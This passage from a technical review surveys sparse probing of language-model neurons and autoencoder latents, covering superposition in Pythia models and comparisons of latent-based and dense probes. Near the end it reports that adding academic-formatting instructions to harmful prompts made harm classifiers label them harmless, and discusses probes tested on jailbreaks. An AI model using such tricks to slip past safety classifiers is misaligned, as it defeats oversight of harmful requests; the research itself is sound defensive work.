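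Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found a similar problem with parts of speech in BERT. A linear probe on 100 neurons reached 98% accuracy with the best ranking, 96% with the difference of means, and 92% with neurons chosen at random. They proposed instead to measure how much different rankings agree on the top neurons, and the difference of means came first by that standard. But agreement is weak evidence that a ranking is right, because methods can share a fault. For example, any two rules that score neurons one at a time could agree on both A and B.

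Gurnee and colleagues offer optimal sparse probing as an answer to Antverg and Belinkov. If the algorithm finishes, a low score can't be due to a poor search among the candidate neurons. This resolves part of the objection, but the best set for one kind of probe may not be the best for another, and a proof about training loss doesn't guarantee the best score on new data. Optimal sparse probing also doesn't show that the model uses the chosen neurons, which was Antverg and Belinkov's other concern. Testing that requires interventions.

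### Reading a curve of score against k

Plotting the held-out score against $k$, with the dense probe's score for comparison, shows roughly how concentrated the information is. If the curve starts near the dense score and stays flat, a single neuron is enough for the task. Derogar Odolou and colleagues found that the trivia questions took more neurons. The score rose quickly over the first few hundred, peaking at 256 in two models and 512 in the third. With 16 neurons, the probe already beat a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream.

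The point where a curve levels off shows how many neurons are sufficient, but more neurons may carry the feature. A sparse probe gains nothing from a neuron that duplicates one already selected. Removing the selected neurons and running the search again can reveal these duplicates. F1 can also level off too early, because it stops improving once the classes are on the correct sides of the threshold, even if more neurons would move them further apart. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found that cross-entropy kept falling as they added neurons beyond the few needed for nearly perfect classification.

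Accuracy can rise slowly as neurons are added even without superposition. If many neurons each have a gap of 0.5 and independent noise, one gives 60% accuracy, 16 give 84% and 64 give 98%, because combining them averages out the noise. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating perpendicular feature directions also makes neurons polysemantic without superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that every neuron can take part in representing every input even when there are no more features than dimensions.

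Even a sharp rise from $k=1$ to $k=3$ has several possible explanations. The feature might be a union of finer features, as "athlete" would be if each sport had its own neuron. It might be an intersection, such as "living female soccer player", with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Or it might be in superposition, with three polysemantic neurons that are all active together only for this feature. Here is an idealized case of each, with neurons that are either on or off:

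| Explanation | Precision and recall of one neuron | F1 for $k=1$, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Union of three equally common sports | 100%, 33% | 0.50, 0.80, 1.00 |
| Intersection of three independent features, each present half the time | 25%, 100% | 0.40, 0.67, 1.00 |
| Superposition of eight equally common phrases, each with a different on-off pattern | 25%, 100% | 0.40, 0.67, 1.00 |

The last two rows match because their activations and labels are identical. Three independent features produce eight equally common on-off patterns, and so do the eight unrelated phrases. In both cases, the positive examples are those with all three neurons on, so no probe or score computed from these data could distinguish the two cases.

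A union is easier to identify. Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together, since each athlete should activate only the neuron for their sport. To tell an intersection from superposition, one has to check what each neuron responds to in other text. A neuron for "female" should respond to women of all kinds, while a polysemantic neuron responds to things with no apparent connection.

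### What precision and recall suggest about a neuron

A neuron's precision and recall suggest whether its own feature is broader or narrower than the label. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect verbs in the largest model they studied (6.9 billion parameters) and found one with high precision but low recall. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so its feature was narrower than the label. A probe for passive verbs found a neuron with high recall but low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on participles that describe nouns.

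High recall with low precision is the more ambiguous result, because a neuron can produce it by responding to a broader feature, to one part of an intersection of features, or to several unrelated features. The training procedure can also produce it. Gurnee and colleagues weighted the two classes equally even when positives were rare, which makes a probe predict positive more often and so raises recall at the expense of precision. They note that all their compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as superposition would predict, but only one in five examples was positive, so the weighting also raises recall relative to precision.

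High precision can also depend on which negative examples the dataset contains. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers when the negatives were random tokens from the papers. Yet less than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the random tokens to lower the score much.

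## What sparse probing found in the Pythia language models

Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron for paper titles, along with many others, by training sparse probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models. The models have similar designs and were trained on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. The smallest has 70 million parameters (trained weights) and 12,288 neurons in 6 layers. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons in 32 layers.

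The features are all yes-or-no properties in ten categories. What the probe read depended on the category:

| Activations the probe read | Categories |
|---|---|
| A single token | Part of speech; grammatical role; word forms such as tense; spelling, such as capital letters; LaTeX markup, such as being in a denominator |
| The last token of a phrase | 21 compound words |
| A person's surname | Facts about people, such as occupation |
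| The average over an excerpt | Human language; programming language; source of the document |

For each feature, the researchers trained probes on every layer of every model and reported the F1 score of the best layer. They used adaptive thresholding to reduce the number of neurons in a probe from 256 to one. Even arbitrary neurons carry some information, so random neurons provide a baseline for the scores. In the researchers' comparison of selection rules, one random neuron averaged an F1 of 0.573 and eight averaged 0.755, while a single well-chosen neuron averaged 0.832.

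### Compound words in early layers

A phrase like "social security" usually reaches a model as two tokens, although it means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such phrases. For each, they collected 2,000 short excerpts ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word and a different second word, and 4,000 ending in a different first word and its second word. A neuron that detects "security" after any word would do badly at distinguishing "social security" from the other excerpts.

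For every phrase, many individual neurons passed almost perfectly. The researchers then recorded the same neurons on hundreds of millions of tokens of ordinary text and found that they responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven" (apparently the start of "International Covenant"). On a larger sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone could therefore mistake the neuron for a detector of German words by looking only at those examples, or for a detector of "prime factors" by looking only at the probe's score.

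Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" and mostly did not respond to the two words when they appeared apart. Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Summing works if these other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose each neuron has a value of 2 on "social security", and on some other phrase one neuron has a value of 4 and the other two have a value of 0. The sum is then 6 for "social security" and 4 for the other phrase.

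Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at a given token. The model never has to handle two at once, so it avoids the kind of interference that makes linear reading harder in the mathematical results. Whether a phrase is present is also usually clear, whereas the model may have to add up many small pieces of evidence to identify a text's language.

Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Shi and colleagues think the evidence supports a narrower claim. The Pythia study didn't show that the layer has more features than neurons, which superposition requires, and the three neurons could each represent a finer feature that "social security" happens to combine. Gurnee and colleagues argued that there are more features than neurons because GPT-3 probably stores information about more people than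 it has neurons (about 5 million) and needs some way to recognize their names. That is plausible, but they didn't measure this in any layer of Pythia.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because it responds to a word regardless of the word's meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 words with several meanings, such as "bank", in nine models, including three from the Pythia family. Neuron activity was more similar between two sentences that used the same word with different meanings than between two that used different words with the same meaning. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. Shared words can't explain the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have none. But the results suggest that a simple count of polysemantic neurons would overstate the amount of superposition,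 at least on text with many ambiguous words.

### Weights and biases

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the models' weights, which requires no probe. They started from an idealized case, like the clock face described earlier, in which a layer stores $m$ features as evenly spaced arrows of length $r$ in a plane, and exactly one feature is active at a time. To detect one feature, a neuron uses that feature's arrow as its input weights, adds a constant $b$ (its bias), and replaces negative totals with zero.

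When its own feature is active, the neuron receives $r^2$. When a neighbouring feature is active, it receives $r^2\cos(2\pi/m)$, which is almost as much if the arrows are close together. For the output to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the weights and bias must satisfy

$$r^2\big(1-\cos(2\pi/m)\big) = 1, \qquad b = -r^2\cos(2\pi/m)$$

The more features share the plane, the larger the weights and the more negative the bias have to be:

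| Features in the plane | Length of the weights, $r$ | Bias, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | −6.5 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

The researchers therefore multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in all seven models. Early layers differed from later ones in the way the construction predicts, and the researchers concluded that roughly the first quarter of the feed-forward layers use substantially more superposition than the rest.

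This evidence is indirect. The construction gives every feature its own neuron, so the crowding is in the residual stream that the neurons read from. It is a guess that features are also crowded among the neurons themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that something other than superposition might produce the same pattern of weights.

A different measure partly supports this. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted features in the smallest Pythia model using sparse autoencoders, with rarely active latents counting for less. In feed-forward layer 1, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, equivalent to 5,600 effective features. The count grew in the early layers and shrank through the middle ones, as the weights would suggest, but then grew again. The count also depends on how well an autoencoder's latents match the model's own features, which is uncertain.

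### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Although superposition is useful, Gurnee and colleagues expected some features to get their own neurons, most likely features of a whole passage, such as its language. These features matter for predicting nearly every token, so interference would be harmful, and they can occur together with many other features.

Sparse probing found single neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seemed to detect French, code in the programming language Go, and text from the US patent office. Recording the neurons' values on every token ruled out narrower features, such as French nouns, and suggested what the neurons are for. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model was active on "return" only in Go. Neurons like this may help the model interpret a token whose meaning depends on context.

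To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The loss rose on the matching kind of text and hardly changed on other kinds. The size of the increase varied widely. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest.

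The effect is 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons, so each neuron may simply matter less when there are more of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that accurate detection by a single neuron is little evidence of its causal importance in the larger model. The effect may also be small because other neurons do the same job and make up for the loss. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, where a group of six neurons promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them did almost no damage, but removing several at once disrupted the predictions. A 0.2% effect could therefore come from either an unimportant neuron or an important one with backups.

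A neuron can identify a feature accurately without being important to the model. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed up on the smallest Pythia model in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They trained one-neuron probes to tell German from English in copies of the model saved throughout its training. 229 neurons reached an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and replacing them one at a time with their average value on English text usually had no noticeable effect on the loss.

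The most accurate neuron, number 669 in layer 3, was an exception. Removing it from the finished model raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. The neuron had reached an F1 of 0.9 by the 13th saved copy of the model, but removing it from the 20th still raised the loss by only 0.4%. The effect grew gradually as neurons in later layers, which complete common German three-token sequences, came to depend on it. So for part of the training, a probe could have accurately detected German from this neuron while the model barely used it.

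The negative examples were all English, so a neuron for "not English" would also have scored well. However, there is separate evidence that neuron 669 concerns German, because its output weights directly raise the probability of common German tokens and have almost no effect on common English ones.

Even the cleanest neurons had exceptions. The French neuron also responded to French names in text that wasn't French, and many of the code neurons did not activate on comments. The language data came entirely from the European Parliament, so the excerpts were similar in topic and style. Gurnee and colleagues call the neurons apparently monosemantic but say that proving it would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

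### Mixed effects of scale

On average, larger models spread their features over fewer neurons, as one might expect since they have more neurons to spare. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. But parts of speech and compound words stayed about the same, and a few simple spelling features were most concentrated in the smallest models.

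Gurnee and colleagues propose two opposing processes as models grow. Larger models learn rarer features, so a fact that a small model handles poorly may get its own neuron in a large one. But larger models may split a broad feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capitals would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific. Some features fitted neither pattern and seemed to gain or lose a good neuron at random.

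Part of the average trend may arise because the search for the best neuron has many more candidates in larger models. The largest model has 16,384 neurons per layer, compared with 2,048 in the smallest, and five times as many layers. However, having more candidates should have helped every category to some degree, and several didn't improve.

Later work describes a similar split in whole populations of neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in independently trained models. They ran pairs of models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each was the one most correlated with the other. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families and had up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number raised to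 a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times as many matched ones, so their share of the total falls.

The matched neurons also became more selective with scale, and their strongest responses shifted towards code and mathematics, while the rest stayed unselective. This may help explain the mixed probing results, since a feature would become easier to read from one neuron only if that neuron belonged to the growing, selective minority. The measure of selectivity is a proxy. For language models, it is based on whether a neuron's output weights favor a small set of tokens, not on everything that activates the neuron.

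Dravid and colleagues also tested one of these neurons, which responds to JavaScript in the largest Pythia model studied here, by using it to rank functions written in several programming languages. The highest-ranked functions, up to a total of 16 million tokens, matched the JavaScript functions with an F1 of 0.98. A second neuron also responded to JavaScript text but had no counterpart in the other model. Its F1 was 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from choosing functions at random, apparently because it responded to web code in general.

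Concentration can change during training as well as with model size. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measured how many neurons it takes to account for half of the causal effect when Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject. The paper reports that fewer are needed as training goes on, even after the model has learned the task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the decline wasn't steady. The count was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000.

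### Checking what a neuron responds to

The athlete neurons show why a neuron with a good probe score needs further study. Gurnee and colleagues collected text ending in the names of athletes from five sports and found neurons in the largest model that picked out the players of one sport. When they computed each neuron's average value for each token in the vocabulary, they found that most responded to anything related to the sport, including players' names. The hockey neuron seemed to be a Canada neuron, presumably because so many hockey players are Canadian. The probe couldn't have revealed these broader responses because its examples all ended in athletes' names.

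The paper-title neuron had an impressive F1 score, but most of its activations were on section headings, not titles. This was visible only in the raw counts. A plot of its values on titles and on other tokens did not show it, because each group was scaled to the same total. The researchers therefore argue that one has to look at what else activates a neuron before naming it.

A neuron's effect on the output can also refine an interpretation. Some neurons were always active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Multiplying their output weights by the unembedding showed that they made most capitalized tokens more likely and most lowercase ones less likely, as expected before a new sentence. But "amazon" and "wordpress" were among the lowercase tokens they promoted most, so these neurons probably also help the model write web addresses, where a lowercase word follows a full stop.

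The probes also found neurons in the largest model that indicated a person's gender or whether the person was alive. But removing individual neurons of this kind had very little effect on the models' answers to questions about people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive. The model may have computed the fact earlier, with the neuron only responding to it, or other neurons may have held the same information.

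Two kinds of feature didn't appear to be concentrated in a few neurons. Prefixes and suffixes were readable with a dense probe but not with a sparse one. The researchers suggest that a model has little need for special neurons here, since the token already contains the information. They also looked for a "falsehood" neuron using true and false statements of fact. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected that a word was unexpected, rather than that the statement was false.

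### Other models and more than one layer

All these results come from one family of models with the same training data, and even the largest was small by the standards of 2023. The features were binary, so the findings may not carry over to quantities such as a person's height. Gurnee and colleagues still expected their basic conclusions to hold for the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.

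Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, repeated the method on 12 newer models and 58 features, including parts of speech, LaTeX, code and human languages. Some were dense models like Pythia, which use all their neurons on every token. The others were mixture-of-experts models, which divide each feed-forward layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Probes on a single neuron often did nearly as well as probes on 64 in the mixture-of-experts models. They did much worse in the dense models, where scores recovered as the probes used more neurons. One mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion parameters per token scored higher than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

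Herbst and colleagues conclude that sending tokens to separate experts makes neurons less polysemantic, but their comparison favors the mixture-of-experts models in some ways. As they acknowledge, the probes used only tokens that the model had sent to the expert being probed, so routing had already done part of the sorting. The reported score is also for the best expert in the best layer, which allows a wider search. Selecting tokens by expert can unbalance the positive and negative classes. If nine out of ten tokens reaching an expert are positive, a probe that always predicts positive has an F1 of 0.95, so the scores are hard to compare unless the classes are rebalanced. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar gap for features related to personalization, but it selected tokens the same way, so it doesn't settle whether routing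 makes neurons less polysemantic.

The evidence for treating neurons as meaningful units is better in a newer dense model, Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues studied how it handles subject-verb agreement, comparing groups of neurons with groups of coordinates from the feed-forward layers' outputs, which come after the neurons and have no privileged axes. The groups of neurons needed to account for the behaviour were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, and they did about as well as sparse autoencoder latents. These tests go further than probing because they are causal, but they cover only one grammatical task.

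Each probe also reads only one layer, so it can miss features that a model builds up over several. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for "an" are in six different layers, so a sparse probe would cover only one of them at a time. On random prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. The researchers then removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, and the probability changed by just 0.08. The ten they kept were the original six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

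A search across 10 million prompts, with no features chosen in advance, found thousands of groups of neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. In tests on new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons could account for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and for the contributions of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. For the other prompts, the model may have used many more neurons at once, or the method may have missed the groups involved.

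## Sparse probes on autoencoder latents compared with ordinary probes

Sparse probes are poorly suited to the coordinates of the residual stream, and even neurons can be polysemantic. Sparse autoencoder latents might be better inputs, because each is supposed to match one recognizable feature.

A sparse probe should also be less prone to overfitting. By Cover's formula, a probe with 16 latents and a constant can fit only half of the possible two-class labellings of 34 examples, although choosing those 16 from many thousands raises the share. When examples are scarce or some labels are wrong, a sparse probe might therefore find the intended feature where a dense one fits chance patterns in the data.

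The drawback is that an autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that dense probes generally did slightly worse on rebuilt activations than on the originals. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activations, so that part can hold a good deal of information about a feature.

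Latents may not improve on neurons either. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on GPT-2 by Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger, in which latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts.

### Training a probe on latents

For Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind. Each latent is a weighted sum of the activation $h$, set to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_j$:

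$$z_j = \begin{cases} u_j \cdot h + c_j & \text{if this exceeds } \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The probe then takes three steps to build:

1. Run the model on the training texts and encode the last token's activation into latents.
2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference of class means.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those $k$ latents, choosing the strength of the penalty on validation data.

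A weighted sum of autoencoder latents is not a linear function of the activation, because each latent is thresholded. If a sparse probe on these latents scores well, a few of them are enough to predict the feature, which is close to linear readability but not the same.

Other studies use different setups. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1, 20 or 100 latents, and in some tests averages them over up to 64 tokens.

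In preliminary runs, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of latents in the autoencoder hardly mattered. Probes did better with a larger $k$ and with autoencoders that have more latents active at once. They used $k=16$ for probes that are easy to inspect and $k=128$ for accuracy. They acknowledge using test scores to make these choices, which slightly favors the latents, but they also chose the layer where the ordinary probes did best.

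### A quiver of arrows

Their 113 datasets include the 21 compound words from the Pythia study, along with harder tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. On each dataset, probes on latents competed with five methods that read the raw activation:

- logistic regression with the usual squared penalty
- logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation
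- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three hidden layers

Each method had ten settings to choose from. Plain logistic regression was the best of the five more often than any other.

Comparing the best latent probe's test score with the best baseline's would be misleading. Suppose six latent probes and one baseline all have a true AUC of 0.90, and chance shifts each test score independently by about 0.01. The best of the six will average about 0.913 and seem to beat the baseline. Someone using probes in practice also couldn't choose this way, because they would have to pick a method before seeing the test results.

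Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked whether latent probes improve a toolkit, or "quiver of arrows". From a set of methods $Q$, they pick the one with the highest validation AUC, $p^*(Q)$, and record its test AUC. They do this with the baselines $B$ alone and again after adding the latent probes $S$. The value of the latents is the difference:

$$\text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big)$$

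In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a latent probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding latent probes to the set of candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because a probe can score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data, and adding several latent probes at once makes this more likely. But the best latent probe also did worse on average than the best baseline when the two were compared directly. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, though latents did clearly better on a few datasets.

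### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

This was the expected result, since a dense probe has little need of help when good data are plentiful. The more informative tests made the data worse in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without latents |
| Imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of the data | Toolkit with and without latents |
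| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one latent probe |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for eight datasets | Logistic regression against one latent probe |

The toolkit comparison requires validation data that resemble the test data, so it doesn't suit the last two conditions. Latents brought no meaningful average gain at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise, and they often did worse under distribution shift. With very few examples, most methods had a perfect validation score and the researchers broke ties in favor of the latents, so the latents' failure in that case can't be due to their not being selected.

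An earlier version of the work, Kantamneni and Engels's 2024 blog post *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing more than 60 datasets. Latent probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time across training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they beat it on about 40% of datasets.

Kantamneni and Engels later explained that some of their early wins had depended on comparing the highest test scores. When they used validation scores instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better on a given dataset. A method that does better a third of the time is of little use if nobody can predict when it will. The label-noise test also changed between the two versions, from 100 latents of a large autoencoder to 128 latents of a much smaller one, so the later result doesn't directly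 refute the earlier one.

### "Living room" in French

One of the distribution shifts shows how a latent can fail. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

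The earlier post describes the same problem with a latent for "control group", which had a perfect AUC in English but did not activate on Spanish, German or French translations. Kantamneni and Engels attribute this to the autoencoder's training data, which was mostly English. Ordinary probes did far better on the translations, so the model's activations did contain information that generalized across languages. The autoencoder had learned a narrower feature than the one present in the activations.

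The researchers also considered whether probes transferred poorly because their other latents picked up accidental patterns in the training texts. For three datasets with poor transfer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the top eight latents and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a logical entailment task, but didn't help identify politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. The ranking was also unreliable. On the French texts, the latent that o1 ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, did slightly better than the one for living rooms.

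### Finding faults in the data

A latent comes with examples of the text that activates it, and often with a written description, so a probe built from latents is easier to inspect than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found several faults in their datasets this way. The best latent for telling AI-written from human text had an AUC of 0.82 and responded mainly to punctuation, which exposed the final-period shortcut described earlier. Anyone relying on the latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have missed this. Another latent separated three sets of news articles by topic with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length.

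The most surprising case was CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent, with an AUC of 0.76, seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent errors looked like errors in the labels. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with human judges.

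The single latent, a 128-latent probe and logistic regression agreed with the vote about equally often overall. On the sentences where the vote and the label differed, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. This fits the idea that a probe with one input can't learn the mistakes in its training labels. But if overall accuracy is equal, a classifier that does better on those sentences must do worse on the others. The comparison also favors any classifier that follows the labels less closely, since it uses only sentences where the label is presumed wrong, and random guessing would get half of those right.

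Ordinary probes could find the same faults. Logistic regression also flagged the sentence about tobacco. When the researchers ran the AI-text probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too was most active on punctuation. They still see a practical advantage for latents, because tools for browsing them already exist. A dense probe also gives only one score, so checking where it is most active might miss a shortcut that was its second or third strongest influence.

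### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that probes on latents could slightly outperform probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues got different results and tried to find out why. One difference in method was that Bricken's team took each latent's highest value over the whole prompt, while Kantamneni's team used only the last token.

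Copying this method made latents look much better, until the baseline could also draw on the whole text. For that, Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much each token should count:

| Latent probe | Probe on raw activations | Datasets won by latents |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
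| Last token or pooled, by validation score | Last token or attention-pooled, by validation score | 8.7% |

The paper describes these as 60 randomly chosen datasets, but it lists results for 46, and the percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins out of 46. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is therefore a difference of five datasets. For tweets expressing happiness, a last-token probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.787 and pooled latents reached 0.853. Attention pooling on raw activations reached 0.851, so nearly all the improvement came from reading more tokens.

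Bricken and colleagues also pooled their raw activations, but they did so by taking the highest value of each coordinate, which works poorly in the residual stream. They suggested that attention pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

### Reports in favor of latents

Weak pooling doesn't explain all the results that favor latents. Bricken and colleagues, who asked readers to treat their report as preliminary, trained classifiers to detect harmful questions about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, classifiers using latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for those using raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The autoencoder had trained on extra biology text, which improved the results on most of the test sets.

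The same report has the clearest example of a useful finding from inspecting a latent. One latent that counted towards "harmless" activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit. The team added three versions of such instructions, one at a time, to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier on latents and the one on raw activations both labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless. Phrases that the team found by inspecting the raw-activation classifier had far less effect on either classifier.

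Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, kept every latent instead of selecting a few. They added up each latent's values over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1. This gave F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for detecting toxic text in several languages, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. But the raw-activation probe used only the last token, so pooling may explain the difference. Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting latents to yes-or-no values and found that it made their probes worse. This wasn't an exact replication, since they used 128 latents and took the highest value instead of the sum.

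The strongest evidence in favor of probes on latents comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses and other personal details in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the probes were trained on synthetic messages instead of real ones. On real messages, probes on latents from Llama-3.1-8B found more of the personal details than probes on raw activations did, even with attention probes as a baseline. Rakuten then deployed the latent probes.

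Goodfire, an interpretability company, is reporting on its own work, but it includes less flattering results. Latents did no better than raw activations on English-only data, and a smaller language model trained specifically for the task matched or beat them. Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from those of earlier studies, including a larger distribution shift, a smaller autoencoder, and a task that labels individual tokens. Its final classifiers were collections of decision trees, which are nonlinear, so the scores don't measure linear readability.

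Goodfire's autoencoder was trained on Japanese as well as English text. This difference in training data may matter more than the choice between latents and activations, since the autoencoders trained mostly on English failed on French. Smith and colleagues also improved their latent probes by training the autoencoder further on chat conversations, but the probes still did not match a dense probe.

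### More layers and more concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, so latents might have an advantage at other layers. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes this less likely. It compared methods at two layers each of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Its 500 concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts containing each one. Each method had 144 labelled examples per concept. The test included difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

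| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Best latent according to the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The difference of class means beat the best latent at all four layers. The comparison seemed to favor the latents because the concepts came from their descriptions, but it also limited them to one latent per concept, while the other methods could use the whole activation.

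The large gap between the two ways of choosing a latent reflects problems with the descriptions more than problems with the latents. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract features. The benchmark also supports only limited conclusions, because the best probe scored just 0.028 higher than the word-count method, which doesn't use the model.

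### What the results say about autoencoders

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Dense probes were nearly perfect. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. This and other disappointing results led the team to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

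The team acknowledges that the comparison was slightly unfair to the latents. By inspecting latents, they had found that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they removed this and other shortcuts before training either kind of probe. The dense probe might otherwise have learned these shortcuts.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether an autoencoder decomposes activations well. He said sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones even if every latent matched a human concept and nothing was missing.

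A simple case supports him. Suppose a perfect autoencoder has a separate latent for each of 100 equally common animals, and the task is to detect any mention of an animal. A probe with 16 latents can recognize only 16% of the positive examples. The other 84% look the same as the negatives, so the AUC is

$$0.16 \times 1 + 0.84 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

A dense probe could add up all 100 directions and score far higher than the sparse probe. The sparse probe's low score would show that the label is broader than the latents, and nothing would be wrong with the decomposition.

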